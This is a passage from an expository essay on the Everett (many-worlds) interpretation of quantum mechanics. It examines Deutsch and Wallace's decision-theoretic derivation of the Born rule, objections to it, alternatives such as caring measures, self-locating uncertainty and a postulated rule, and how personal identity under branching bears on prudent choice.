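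If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, erasure leaves the reward with weight 0.9 after one act and 0.1 after the other. Further erasure can't remove this difference, because under the Schrödinger equation the total weight of everything that develops from a branch stays constant. So the weights are what remains after she has erased everything she is indifferent to.

For unequal weights, suppose act C pays the reward on a branch of weight 2/3:

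C: √(2/3) |up⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |no reward⟩

The successor who has the reward can make another measurement, with two equally weighted results X and Y that nobody cares about:

|up⟩ |reward⟩ → √½ |X⟩ |reward⟩ + √½ |Y⟩ |reward⟩

Since √(2/3) × √½ = √(1/3), the whole state becomes

√(1/3) |X⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |Y⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |no reward⟩

Act D, by comparison, is a single measurement with three equally weighted results, two of which give the reward. After erasure, D and the split version of C end in the same state. The successor is indifferent to the extra measurement, so the original person must be indifferent between C and D. A person who counted branches would instead value C at half the reward and D at two thirds.

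Dividing branches in this way works for any weights that are fractions. Deutsch handles other weights by bounding them between fractions. Suppose a game pays 10 on branches with a total weight of 1/√2, which is about 0.7071, and nothing on the rest. Raising that weight to 0.708 can only improve the game, and lowering it to 0.707 can only make it worse. The game is therefore worth between 7.07 and 7.08, and closer fractions narrow the range to a single value. Wallace's formal proof doesn't need this step, because branching availability allows a branch to be split in any proportions. He splits the branches of both acts until the pieces match in weight and reward, and then erases the remaining differences. It follows that a person must be indifferent between any two acts that give every reward the same total weight.

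It also follows that she cannot ignore branches just because their weight is small. Suppose she ignored every outcome with a weight of 0.001 or less. Some acts divide her whole future into 1,000 branches of exactly that weight. She would ignore each of them, so she would not care about anything that happened to her. If she has any preferences at all, she must give some importance to every branch whose weight is above zero. This and diachronic consistency imply that, if two acts lead only to the same two rewards, she must prefer the act that gives more weight to the better one.

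The last part of the proof replaces chances with weights in the definition of utility. The patient's rating of 80 for life with her illness now means that she is indifferent between the illness and an act that leads to a cure (rated 100) with weight 0.8 and death (rated 0) with weight 0.2. Suppose an act leads to a cure with weight 0.5, the illness with weight 0.3 and death with weight 0.2. Her successors with the illness would be indifferent between keeping it and exchanging it for a measurement that cures them with weight 0.8 and kills them with weight 0.2. After the exchange, a cure has a total weight of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74 and death has a weight of 0.26, so the act is worth 74. The weighted mean gives the same answer, 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 = 74.

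The two continuity axioms have a smaller role. Wallace uses them to exclude rewards that are infinitely or infinitesimally better than others, and to cover acts with infinitely many possible rewards. He also checks that the axioms are consistent by describing a simple model in which they all hold.

The worst-branch and best-branch rules violate diachronic consistency. If a successor who has +10 would rather have +20, his preference makes no difference under the worst-branch rule as long as another successor has −50. Under the best-branch rule, improving a branch makes no difference if it remains worse than the best.

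Wallace thinks the argument is ultimately about symmetry. People have long assigned equal probabilities to the faces of a die because the faces are alike. But if the world has one future, only one face can come up, so something has to break the symmetry. Any explanation of the odds must therefore include an assumption about how the die started out. If the world branches, all the results occur, and nothing needs to break the symmetry.

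### Whether extra branching can matter

Wallace admitted in 2005 that branching indifference is far from obvious, and that it does not seem unreasonable to want as many successors as possible. One of his defences is that nobody could act on such a wish. He compares it with wanting to date only people whose bodies contain a prime number of atoms. Since nobody could count the atoms, a person who claimed to want this would choose partners on other grounds, and these would arguably be her real preferences. His main defence is that there is no definite number of branches to care about.

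Mallah replies that people might take branching into account roughly, for example by producing entropy faster. Wallace denies that any strategy could even approximate caring about the number of branches. If that number depends on how the world is described as much as Wallace and Saunders argue, there is no definite number of successors that a person could increase by warming a room.

Mallah's other objection is to erasure, and it applies even if nobody can count branches. The person doesn't care for its own sake whether the particle was up or down, but the physical details she erases might determine how much each branch should count in her decision, which she does care about. So her indifference to the details themselves is no reason to think that erasing them is harmless. The number of branches is one feature that might determine how much a branch counts, and Albert's rule uses another,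 the agent's body mass.

### Albert's rule and consistency over time

Wallace replies that Albert's rule violates diachronic consistency. The earlier act, which leads to +10 with branch weight 0.9 and −50 with branch weight 0.1, is worth +4 if the agent weighs 80 kilograms on both branches. If she could make her successor weigh 120 kilograms on the good branch and 60 on the bad one, the branches would count in the ratio 108 to 6, and the act would be worth about +6.8. So she has a reason to hire minders who will overfeed one successor and starve the other. Yet she has no preference about her body weight as such, and neither do her successors, who will resist the minders.

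According to Wallace, widespread conflict of this kind would make action impossible, because plans take time and later selves have to cooperate. He accepts that limited conflict occurs, as when someone asks a friend not to let her order a third glass of wine. He also accepts that it might be callous but not irrational to make a copy of oneself, send it to do a dangerous job and take steps to stop it from refusing. But branching happens all the time, and if people treated their successors this way after every branching, they could not carry out any plans.

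This defence shows that people need to be consistent in general. It works less well against someone who violates the axiom only in a few important decisions, such as the patient's. In 2005, Wallace distinguished between widespread failures of the weighted-mean rule, which would make it useless, and failures confined to contrived cases, which would leave it a good guide elsewhere. A person with unusual preferences about one operation could still plan the rest of her life.

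Mallah argues that Albert's agent need not conflict with her successors. Suppose the amount of consciousness in a person increased with body mass. Someone who thought that a good life counted for more if it contained more consciousness would then want to be heavy on good branches. Her successor on such a branch would still want to be heavy, for the same reason, so she would not need a minder.

Mallah's version is coherent, but it is no longer an alternative to the weighted mean. An agent who values consciousness before and after branching cares about her mass, so the description of her rewards should include it. She can multiply the utility of each branch by the amount of consciousness there, then apply the weighted-mean rule to the results. Wallace allows this in a passage that Mallah quotes, where he says that a person's utility function can include any change to a branch that she cares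 about. Mallah disagrees with treating such changes this way, but if the agent maximizes the total, she will rank her options the same whether she counts consciousness as part of a branch's importance or as part of its utility.

Another of Mallah's examples is harder to accommodate. Bob can inherit $1 million, or he can split into two identical copies who inherit $500,000 each. He would rather have $1 million than $500,000, so according to Mallah, diachronic consistency requires him not to split. Mallah thinks that most people should prefer the split, since it adds to the amount of human life. If the two copies live in the same world, Wallace's axioms permit that preference, because "two people with $500,000 each" can be a distinct reward. If they live on different quantum branches, the split doubles the amount of life only if branching multiplies value, and the axioms imply that it does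 not.

Adam Elga's example of a preference for variety raises a related problem. Wallace asks why the successor who ends up with the second-best option doesn't switch to the best, since this would not affect the successor who already has it. If he would switch, the original plan violates diachronic consistency. If he would rather keep to the plan, the plan belongs in the description of his reward, as a fair coin toss does.

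### Exact axioms for inexact branches

Kent (2013), in *One world versus many*, objects to the whole method. He calls it incoherent to build an exact mathematical theory of decision, as Wallace does, on branches and weights that decoherence leaves somewhat vague. He also argues that even if branches and weights were exactly defined, some coherent and rational strategies would violate some of the axioms. He uses simple imaginary worlds to show that branches can have weights that play no part in rational decisions or in testing theories.

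Wallace acknowledges that his model is artificially precise about how finely to divide the macroscopic states. He argues that branching indifference is partly meant to stop people from exploiting this precision, because it rules out any strategy that depends on exactly how the model divides those states.

However finely one divides a branch, the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole, apart from the tiny amount of interference that decoherence leaves. In the example with +10 and −50, the weight of the bad branch would have to rise from 0.1 to above 1/6 before the weighted-mean rule favored declining. Vagueness that left the weight uncertain by one part in a thousand would not affect that choice. People can therefore use the rule with inexact weights, but this does not fully answer Kent, who is challenging the proof. The proof needs two acts to end in exactly the same state,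 and Wallace does not prove that a person must be nearly indifferent between acts that end in nearly the same state. The reply also does not answer Kent's claim about exactly defined branches, which concerns the axioms.

### Whether the axioms assume the conclusion

Mallah's most serious charge is that Wallace assumes what he set out to prove. Mallah argues that diachronic consistency makes sense only if the total importance of a person's successors stays the same as they branch. Squared amplitude is one of very few quantities that quantum mechanics conserves in this way, so once Wallace has assumed that importance is conserved, he needs little further argument to conclude that importance is weight. Arve (2020), in *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule*, similarly objects that several proofs, including Wallace's, assume without proof that probability is conserved or that it does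 not depend on what happens later.

A 2005 thought experiment by Wallace helps locate the assumption. He imagined a universe that splits into branches without weights. A bet for the decay of an atom and a bet against it lead, after erasure, to the same pair of branches, so people there must treat the two branches as equally important. The same reasoning gives one third to each branch of a three-way split. But if one branch of a two-way split then splits in two, the final state can be the same as after a single three-way split, so that branch would have to count for both one half and two thirds. No strategy in that universe satisfies all the principles, which are similar to the later axioms but simpler.

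The axioms lead to a contradiction in a universe without weights, so they do not implicitly contain the Born rule. They require a quantity that divides when branches split and keeps the same total, and quantum physics provides one. But Mallah and Arve are right that the axioms impose conservation from the start. Mallah describes a universe with slightly different laws, in which the total squared amplitude changes over time, and changes differently on different branches. He thinks its inhabitants could still act rationally by adding up the quality and amount of their experience over time. If so, rational action does not require conserving importance in every universe, even if doing so is a natural choice in a universe with our physics.

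The derivation may also be circular at an earlier stage. Wallace needs decoherence to define the branches, which means ignoring very small interference terms. Physicists usually justify this by saying that such terms have a very low probability, which relies on the Born rule. Arve calls this circularity unacceptable. According to Arve, Wallace answers that squared amplitude is an objective measure of size in the theory before anyone interprets it as a probability. Arve asks what justifies that measure, and proposes instead adding a postulate that squared amplitudes describe where a physical system is located.

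*The Everett Interpretation* gives a fuller reply. Physicists use the language of probability to describe decoherence, but they can restate the theory without it. They can say that a system's amplitudes are sharply peaked around a certain path, instead of saying that the system will very probably follow that path. To test whether a small term matters, they can include the measuring device in the calculation and check whether the term affects the position of the device's pointer. This removes the most obvious circularity, though someone who thinks small amplitudes might matter could ask the same question about the pointer.

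### Which premises are judgements of value

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher of physics, has suggested in seminars that any transitive ranking of acts should be acceptable in a branching world. The theory is deterministic, and he thinks that decision theory for a deterministic world requires only transitivity. Wallace replies that even in a deterministic world, people need to be consistent over time and must not value the same state of affairs differently under different descriptions. Deutsch was more cautious about his assumptions. He said that applying ordinary decision theory to a quantum world was a substantive assumption, and that physics could never determine what is rational.

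The four axioms about available acts are idealizations about what is physically possible, not requirements on preferences. Microstate indifference is close to a definition, because if a person cared about some microscopic detail, Wallace would say the model defined its macroscopic states too coarsely. Ordering is the most plausible as a requirement of rationality, since a person with circular preferences has no settled answer about what to do.

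State supervenience is partly of the same kind. The same apparatus can count as measuring a particle's spin or its position, and it would be irrational to accept a bet under one description and refuse it under the other. But Wallace also uses the axiom to ignore how a state came about, which is a stronger assumption. Someone who cares about the process, perhaps because she thinks that only a fair procedure can justify an unequal result, can accept the axiom only if she counts the process as part of the reward.

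Continuity rules out the view that some suffering is so terrible that no benefit could justify it, however small the weight of the branch where it occurs. Huw Price has raised a worry of this kind about successors who suffer for the benefit of others. Wallace defends continuity by arguing that no real agent can distinguish between acts with unlimited precision, but this limit on human abilities doesn't settle whether every harm can be outweighed. He concedes that one could drop the axiom and keep most of the theorem, but would then have to allow infinite utilities.

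If the number of branches is undefined, a person cannot reasonably care about it, so part of branching indifference follows from the physics. But the axiom also implies that turning one life into several, each as good as the original, adds no value, and someone who accepts the physics can still dispute that.

Of the axioms, diachronic consistency involves the largest value judgement. In a world with one future, it requires a person not to work against her later self. In a branching world, it also requires her to judge a set of lives by what each successor would prefer for their own branch, without asking how those lives compare. The patient may think a cure for some of her successors does not justify certain death for others, even though none of the cured ones would give up the cure. To accept the axiom, she has to include this concern in the utilities she assigns to the separate branches.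 If she thinks the concern applies to the set of branches as a whole, she rejects the axiom because of her values, without making any mistake about the physics.

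## Using the weights without the proof

Someone who rejects one of Wallace's axioms can still use the weighted-mean rule if she has another reason to treat branch weights as she used to treat chances. Weights might measure how much she should care about each branch, or how confident she should be that she is on it. Or treating weights this way might need no more justification than relying on chances does in a world with one future.

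### Caring about each branch by its weight

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) denies that a person who knows the quantum state can be uncertain about a coming measurement. To be uncertain, she would have to think she doesn't know some fact. Before the spin measurement, a doctor knows that one of his successors will see "up" and another will see "down". If he asks what his only successor will see, his question has no answer, because he will have more than one. Greaves compares this to asking exactly where an unmeasured electron is.

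Greaves argues that decision theory, which is ordinarily about choice under uncertainty, works just as well without it. A person in a branching world considers several successors because they will all exist, whereas in a world with one future she considers them because she doesn't know which one will exist. The calculation is the same, but the numbers that used to be probabilities are now a caring measure.

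Greaves, who hates olives, imagines being asked to sign a form. If she signs, her successor on the "up" branch has to eat olives and her successor on the "down" branch gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose she values chocolate at 1, olives at −1 and nothing at 0. With weights of 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", signing is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so she should refuse. If the weights were reversed, signing would be worth +0.8, and she would sign because she cared more about the successor with the chocolate, not because she thought she would probably become that successor.

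A person's bets reveal her caring measure. If she cares about the "up" branch to degree 0.9, she is indifferent between paying 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 there and not buying it. If she buys it, her successor in the "up" branch gains 10 cents and the other loses 90, so the weighted sum is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

None of this shows that 0.9 is the right degree. Greaves thinks that Deutsch's proof and Wallace's early versions of it are valid but cannot persuade a doubter, because they assume measurement neutrality. Someone who is certain that every outcome will happen might well care how a device branches. Greaves therefore accepts caring by weight as partly a basic principle and supports it by elimination. Branch counting fails because there is no definite number of branches, and she finds that other simple rules fail for similar reasons. Suppose, for example, that someone squares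 each weight again and rescales the results to sum to one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01. But if a finer description divides the "up" branch into nine parts of weight 0.1, the same rule gives "up" a total of 0.9.

A person could still write down a preference between every pair of acts, with no principle behind the list. Greaves grants that such a list can be consistent. But decision theorists reject some consistent preferences as unreasonable when there is only one future, and she thinks they may do the same when the world branches.

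Greaves also compares caring by weight with prudence. If a person is only a series of stages linked by memory and causation, why should the present stage care about later ones? Greaves answers that caring about them is simply what self-interest is. A person could consistently refuse to care, but few do, because people who neglected their later selves tended to die out. Similarly, people who neglect their high-weight successors tend to die out on high-weight branches. Greaves recognizes that this won't move someone who doesn't care about weight, since he has no special reason to mind dying out on those branches. Her argument shows that caring by weight is reasonable and has no serious systematic rival. But it is required only in the sense that prudence is, so a person can reject it without contradicting herself.

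### Not knowing one's own branch

Vaidman looks for uncertainty after the measurement instead. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter, 2026) describes a version of Vaidman's thought experiment in which a person sleeps through a measurement and a machine carries her to one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. An observer then wakes in each room. Each may know the whole quantum state and still not know which room she is in.

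Sebens and Carroll argue that every real measurement involves a brief period like this. Decoherence in an ordinary device takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so the world has branched well before anyone registers the result. They derive the Born rule for this period from one principle, that a person's confidence about a device's reading should depend only on the state of herself and the device.

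Suppose Alice has measured a particle whose two results have equal weight, but has not looked. One display shows the result. A second shows a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down". In another possible setup, a technician has swapped the symbols:

Setup 1: √½ |up, heart⟩ + √½ |down, diamond⟩

Setup 2: √½ |up, diamond⟩ + √½ |down, heart⟩

If we leave out the second display, Alice and the first display are in the same state in both setups, so "down" must have the same probability in both. If we leave out the first display instead, the same reasoning applies to the heart. But the heart goes with "up" in setup 1 and with "down" in setup 2. Therefore

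P₁(up) = P₁(heart) = P₂(heart) = P₂(down) = P₁(down)

and each result has a probability of one half.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the middle step would fail, because the heart would have a weight of 0.9 in one setup and 0.1 in the other. Sebens and Carroll deal with unequal weights by adding displays that divide the larger branch. Here the displays would produce nine "up" branches and one "down" branch, each with a weight of 0.1. Similar swaps show that all ten are equally probable, so "up" has a probability of 0.9. By the principle, the probability is the same without the extra displays.

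The derivation depends almost entirely on the principle, and Sebens and Carroll call it provisional. They don't apply the principle when a change elsewhere creates an ordinary duplicate of the observer, for example on another planet, because she might be that duplicate. Yet on their account a quantum measurement elsewhere also creates more copies of Alice, and they concede that this could conceivably matter. They also assume that the whole world branches whenever any part of it does, so events in the Andromeda galaxy constantly split people on Earth. Wallace defended a version of another view in 2012, on which Alice doesn't branch until the result affects her, so before then there is only one Alice and she can't be unsure which copy she is.

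Timing is the more serious difficulty for the patient, because she has to choose before the device fires, and Sebens and Carroll agree that she is not uncertain then. They suggest that people should make the choice that their successors, before seeing the result, will wish they had made. Suppose Alice is offered a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if the result is "down", and the two results have equal weight. After the measurement, each of her successors who has not yet looked values the bet at 0.5 × $50 − $20 = $5. They will all wish that she had taken the bet, so she should take it.

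Sebens and Carroll admit that this reply has gaps. It needs a principle that makes people defer to their successors, and they think the available ones, including Wallace's diachronic consistency, wrongly count some people who face duplication as irrational. It also works only if each successor cares only about her own branch. If Alice's successors care instead about the average gain across branches, counted equally, a later split of the "up" branch can make them wish she had refused, because the number of branches changes over time. Finally, someone might see the result at the moment of branching. Sebens and Carroll answer that the advice is the same however short the delay, so it would be odd for it to change when there is none.

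Greaves thinks that this kind of argument succeeds but obscures the reason for the choice. If she signs the form, it is because she cares more about the successor who gets chocolate, not because her successors will briefly not know who they are.

### Whether chance is any better off

The philosopher David Papineau argues that critics hold the Everett interpretation to a double standard, because they demand a reason to act on weights when nobody has given a compelling reason to act on chances in a world with one future. Suppose the patient lives in such a world, accepts the treatment because the chance of a cure is 0.9, and dies. The obvious defence of her choice, that people who act on chances usually do well, itself relies on a chance. They do well only if the frequencies turn out close to the chances, which is very probable but not certain.

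*The Everett Interpretation* extends the comparison to behaviour. A person who doesn't know whether a flood will come has to prepare for both a flood and dry weather. So does a person who knows that a flood will come on some branches and not on others, because whatever she does beforehand will be in place on all of them. In both cases she should insure, which leaves her with less when there is no flood and more when there is one. This is a good reason to hedge, but it doesn't settle how much insurance to buy.

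Some people in a branching world are also certain to see misleading frequencies, such as 500 results of "up" in 1,000 trials of the spin measurement. *The Everett Interpretation* replies that the same thing happens somewhere in any large enough universe with a single future. In both cases, the people who see such results are unlucky. The article adds that the Everett interpretation does better than its rivals, because the Deutsch–Wallace proof explains why probability should guide choice, and no theory of chance in a single world has matched it. Someone who rejects the proof cannot claim this advantage.

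Kent rejects the parity argument partly because he thinks people in a one-future world could do physics without basic probabilities. A theory could combine a simple rule with an unspecified string of binary digits, which together would yield every experimental result. Physicists would prefer theories with simpler rules and shorter strings. For example, a list of 1,000 spin results, 900 of them "up", can be encoded in fewer than 500 digits, while an arbitrary list needs 1,000. Kent says this account has no counterpart for many worlds, because if every list of results occurs on some branch, there is no single list to compress.

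If Kent is right, people with one future can test theories in a way that people in a branching world cannot. It is less clear that he has answered Papineau's argument about action, because the patient must decide before anyone knows the digits that determine what happens to her. Even if he has not, the parity argument shows at most that acting on weights needs no more justification than acting on chances. Baxter reports that Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, rejected the comparison in 2014 because she thinks branch weights, unlike ordinary probabilities, do not connect a theory to the particular results we observe.

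### What the evidence requires

The evidence for quantum mechanics consists largely of frequencies, so a person who adopts a measure other than weight may lose her reason to believe in branches.

Sebens and Carroll give an example of how weights allow people to learn from results. Alice knows that a particle is in one of two states. In state 1, "up" has a weight of 0.9, and in state 2, it has a weight of 0.1. She starts with equal confidence in each and then sees "up". By Bayes' rule, her new confidence in state 1 is

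(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The calculation comes out differently if she replaces the weights with another number:

| What she uses | "Up" in state 1 | "Up" in state 2 | Confidence in state 1 after seeing "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Whether someone sees the result | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An equal count of two branches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under either alternative, her confidence would stay at 0.5 even after a thousand "up" results in a row. Greaves concludes that, without something like probability, the Everett interpretation could be true but nobody could have good reason to believe it.

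Greaves conjectures that the caring measure can solve this problem too. She adapts a familiar argument from ordinary probability theory. If people revise their beliefs other than by Bayes' rule, a bookmaker can offer them a series of bets, some before the evidence arrives and some after, that each seem fair to them at the time but together guarantee a loss. In a branching world, the caring measure sets the price at which a person will bet before the measurement. The same series of bets then loses money on every branch, which Greaves considers just as bad as losing whatever happens. So a person who cares by weight should revise her confidence in quantum mechanics as if the weights were probabilities. Greaves concedes that the argument has no force against someone who insists that the measurement result is irrelevant to the theory and leaves her confidence unchanged.

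Greaves later argued that evidence can support the Everett interpretation even if nobody is uncertain before a measurement, and she and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold developed this view within decision theory. One worry is that Alice learns nothing about the particle's state when she sees "up", because she already knew that someone would see "up" in either case. She has learned only that she is that person. Greaves and Myrvold hold that learning where one is can still be evidence about what the world is like, and Sebens and Carroll agree. Kent argues that Greaves and Myrvold's account fails. He claims that guiding decisions and supporting theories are logically separate roles, and that weights could exist without playing either role. If he is right, Greaves needs a further reason to think that a measure of concern can also be a measure of evidence.

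How freely a person can choose a measure other than weight depends on how frequencies count as evidence. If Greaves is right that evidence depends on how much people care about their successors, someone who cares about her successors equally, whichever of two results they see, cannot learn the weights from frequencies and so loses the usual evidence for quantum mechanics. If evidence depends instead on how confident people are about which branch they are in, as Sebens and Carroll think, a person could keep that evidence and still base her concern on something other than weight. But her successors would regret some of her choices before they had seen any result.

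### Adlam and Barandes against every route

Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that defenders of the many-worlds interpretation cannot obtain the Born rule by any method. They begin with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of which are red. The fraction of red marbles, 43%, becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble by a method that ignores colour. In a branching world, all the outcomes occur and nothing corresponds to the draw. They then consider adding the Born rule as an axiom of physics, deducing it from other premises, and inferring it from past experience.

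An axiom about probabilities has to apply to something, but the basic physics of the Everett interpretation contains only the quantum state and the equation by which it changes. Branches, devices and observers emerge from these. Adlam and Barandes compare the proposal to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then adding an axiom that they are yellow. The properties of derived things have to follow from the physics that produces them. A defender could make branches basic, but would give up the claim that the interpretation adds nothing to the standard equations. A theory with similar machinery for picking out one branch as real would be no more complicated, and would contain only one world.

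They argue that deduction fails because no valid argument leads from premises that don't mention probability to numerical probabilities. Adding real chances to the physics would contradict the interpretation's determinism. A sceptic would have no reason to obey an added rule that people should match their confidence to the weights. The rule would also make no sense in most possible worlds, which have no amplitudes, so it is unlikely to be a basic principle of reason. And if physicists could protect their theories with rules of this kind, they could no longer test one theory against another.

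Adlam and Barandes argue that more general principles do no better. A dartboard looks the same after any rotation, but this gives no information about where a dart will land unless the thrower also favours no direction. Branching has no equivalent of the thrower, so they see no reason for symmetries of the quantum state to guide anyone's confidence. Principles of rational choice, such as Wallace's axioms, have a different problem. The natural reason to follow them is that they make success more likely, which assumes a notion of probability. On some branches, people who ignore all sensible advice do very well. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who prospers by doing the opposite of what seems wise. Without probabilities, nobody can rule out being one on the grounds that it is unlikely.

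Betting arguments seem to avoid this because they are meant to show that the bettor loses on every branch. Adlam and Barandes reply that the loss is not guaranteed, since the bookmaker fails to collect on some branches of tiny weight. Wallace has suggested that structures with extremely small amplitudes are not robustly present. But this requires a cut-off, and Adlam and Barandes ask what sets it. They also ask why leaving out a tiny amplitude should make only a small difference to what people observe. An astronomer who treats a slightly flattened planet as a sphere can calculate the error in her predictions. A defender of the Everett interpretation cannot calculate the error from leaving out a branch until the theory predicts what people will observe, which requires the probabilities she is trying to derive.

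The remaining option is to expect Born frequencies in future simply because people have seen them in the past. This inference works only if the world is uniform in the right way. The quantum state does develop according to a fixed law, but every possible series of results follows every possible past. A physicist who has seen 900 "up" results in 1,000 trials has successors who see each possible sequence next. One might add an axiom that "we" are on a branch where the Born frequencies continue. Adlam and Barandes object that this would put particular observers into the basic laws of physics. No observation could support the axiom, because what a person has seen makes no difference to which continuations exist. It would also be unclear why a person could learn from other people's experiments where she will end up. They also don't accept the Born rule as the best explanation of the evidence,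 because they don't think that stipulating it explains anything.

They can't rule out a fourth method, but it would have to show how scientists could have reached the Everett interpretation by the methods they actually used. It would also have to preserve the evidence for classical physics, which scientists needed to build their instruments.

Sebens and Carroll start from a premise about rational confidence, so they are not trying to produce probability from nothing. Adlam and Barandes's most important objection to them is therefore the lack of a dart thrower. If Adlam and Barandes are right, a person can assign a probability to her own location only if some process placed her there. Elga's example of Dr. Evil, which Sebens and Carroll discuss, casts doubt on this requirement. Dr. Evil learns that somebody has built an exact copy of him and his moon base on Earth. No lottery decided which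 of the two he is, yet several accounts of rational belief imply that he should be 50% confident that he is on the moon. Adlam and Barandes accept that their argument extends to such cases, and doubt that there are rationally compelling probabilities in arguments about large universes or about whether we live in a simulation. Anyone who is sure that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident has a reason to think that Adlam and Barandes demand too much.

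### Postulating the probabilities

Baxter defends adding the Born rule as a postulate. He agrees that the rule does not follow from the rest of the theory, but notes that collapse theories also have to postulate their probabilities. He also asks what the postulate would be about if every outcome occurred.

His answer is that it concerns the result recorded by each later observer who continues the present one. After the spin measurement, there is an observer whose record is "up" and another whose record is "down". Define a variable X whose value, for each of these observers, is the record that observer has. The postulate is

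Pr(X = up) = 0.9 and Pr(X = down) = 0.1

An "up" record is certain to exist, but this is a different claim from X = up. Baxter compares the situation to dealing the four aces to four players. Somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, and each player has a 1/4 probability of getting it. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because the players are distinct before the deal, while both later observers continue the same earlier person. But he argues that the players' earlier separateness is not needed, because the probabilities come from the law for the deal. Baxter coins the pronoun "we-I" for a speaker who has several futures, each with its own single record.

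On this basis he answers Adlam and Barandes. He agrees that the fraction of red marbles is not a probability by itself, and says his postulate supplies the missing step. A process that selected one outcome could follow any probability law, so selection alone would not produce the Born rule either. He also rejects the comparison with yellow tables. A table's colour is a physical property that the underlying physics already fixes, whereas his postulate changes nothing physical and only interprets weights that the quantum state already fixes. Those weights may be slightly vague for large objects, but so is the mass of a chair, because there is no exact fact about which particles at its surface belong to it.

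Baxter's reply about induction is the strongest. Adlam and Barandes claim that very few branches conform to the Born rule. Baxter says this is true only if every sequence of results counts equally. In the earlier run of ten spin measurements, the 11 sequences with nine or ten "up" results were about 1% of the total but had 74% of the weight. In longer runs, sequences close to the Born frequencies become even rarer by count, while their share of the weight approaches one. If the postulate holds, people should expect such frequencies, and very different frequencies count against the theory. Adlam and Barandes would have to refute the postulate before they could call those sequences improbable. Baxter accepts that the postulate does not explain why the probabilities have these values, but neither does the corresponding law in a collapse theory.

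Baxter shows that a defender can state the Born rule as a postulate about emergent records and test it in the usual way. He is less convincing when he says that a person's uncertainty before the measurement concerns the different records that the later observers will have. Greaves would reply that the person already knows what all those records will be and which observer will have each one, so there is no fact left for her to be uncertain about. Baxter could drop the claim about uncertainty and keep the postulate, but he would then need another account of how objective probability should affect her choices.

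He does not offer a theory of rational action, and says that prediction and testing do not require one. But the patient needs one. If she accepts his postulate, she has reason to believe quantum mechanics and can assign a probability of 0.1 to the record of her death. She can still ask whether a death that is certain to happen on some branch should count for no more than a 10% risk of death.

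## Deciding which future people count as oneself

Suppose a doctor bets his pension on the spin measurement. If the device reads "up", he retires in comfort, and if it reads "down", he retires poor. If the world doesn't branch, he will lead one of these two lives, but he doesn't know which. If it does branch, there will be a comfortable man and a poor man, and both will remember making the bet. To plan prudently, the doctor has to know whose welfare counts as his own.

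The doctor can't be the same person as both the comfortable man and the poor man. Identity is transitive, so those two would then be the same person, although they lead separate lives. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) takes three possible answers from earlier work by Saunders: the doctor continues as neither man, as both in some looser sense than identity, or as just one.

### Three accounts of survival

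Derek Parfit thought that the question "which of them will really be me?" has no deep answer, because there is nothing more to find out once the doctor knows all the physical and psychological facts about the two men. He argued that what matters is psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to a later one. Both men have this link to the doctor, so he has the same kind of reason to care about each as he would if there were only one successor. Theodore Sider reached a similar position by treating "I" as a name for a momentary stage of a person. The doctor's present stage "will be" both the comfortable man and the poor man, but this relation isn't transitive, so the two men need not be the same person.

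On either version, a doctor who knows the quantum state has nothing left to be uncertain about, so he needs something like Greaves's caring measure. Parfit's view does not provide such a measure, so the doctor needs a separate argument for caring about the two men in the ratio 9 to 1.

David Lewis held that a person is a whole life, made up of stages from birth to death. Two lives can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Saunders and Wallace applied this idea to quantum branching in 2008. On this overlap view, two doctors shared one body before the measurement. Each had a single retirement ahead of him, so "I don't know whether I'll be poor" could be true in its everyday sense.

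But before the fork, the two doctors share one brain and one train of thought. If a single thought belongs to both, it is hard to see how that thought could express one man's doubt about which of the two he is. Saunders and Wallace answer that persons, not stages, do the thinking, so one event in the brain can be two people's thoughts, each about himself. Someone who believes that mental facts depend entirely on physical facts may think this attributes too many thoughts to one brain state. Prudence is also odd on this view, because the doctors share every decision until the fork, so neither can provide for himself alone.

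On the divergence view, the two men never share a brain. *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Wilson 2013) defends a version in which every macroscopic object and event exists in only one world, so each of the two matching worlds has its own doctor, who has one future and doesn't know which it is. Wilson adds that each world is a complete possibility and that "actual" works like "here", so people in every world correctly call their own world actual. The other man's poverty is then something that might have happened to the doctor but didn't, and ordinary prudence needs almost no change.

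An older proposal by Deutsch has the same advantage. According to *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (Marchildon 2015), it holds that there are infinitely many worlds and that their number never changes. A measurement sorts them into groups whose sizes match the Born probabilities. This also removes the worry that matter and energy multiply whenever a world splits.

The physics is compatible with both overlap and divergence. The mathematics describes a history as a sequence of properties, such as "the device is on at noon". That property can stand for one particular event, which all histories containing it share, or for a type of event, of which each history can have its own instance. Wilson accepts that the formalism allows both readings and recommends divergence because it makes better sense of statements about the future. That is a reasonable basis for choosing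 a way of speaking but a weaker one for deciding how much to care, since the same poor man exists on both readings and his life is just as hard.

The choice between Parfit's view and the divergence view makes little difference to how the doctor values the pension. If comfort has a utility of 80 and poverty 20, the stake is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. On Parfit's view this number combines his concern for two successors, and on the divergence view it is the utility he should expect for himself.

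Price (2008) explains in *Decisions, Decisions* that an account of identity can matter little because decision theory requires people to care about outcomes, but not to experience them. A woman on her deathbed can prefer that a child be happy in ten years and weigh her options accordingly, although she has no future self. Price imagines short-lived creatures for whom every choice is like this, and who could use decision theory just as we do. So the doctor can choose without first settling what he is, as long as he settles what he cares about. His view of identity affects the choice only if his concern depends on it.

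### A gamble that leaves some branches without a successor

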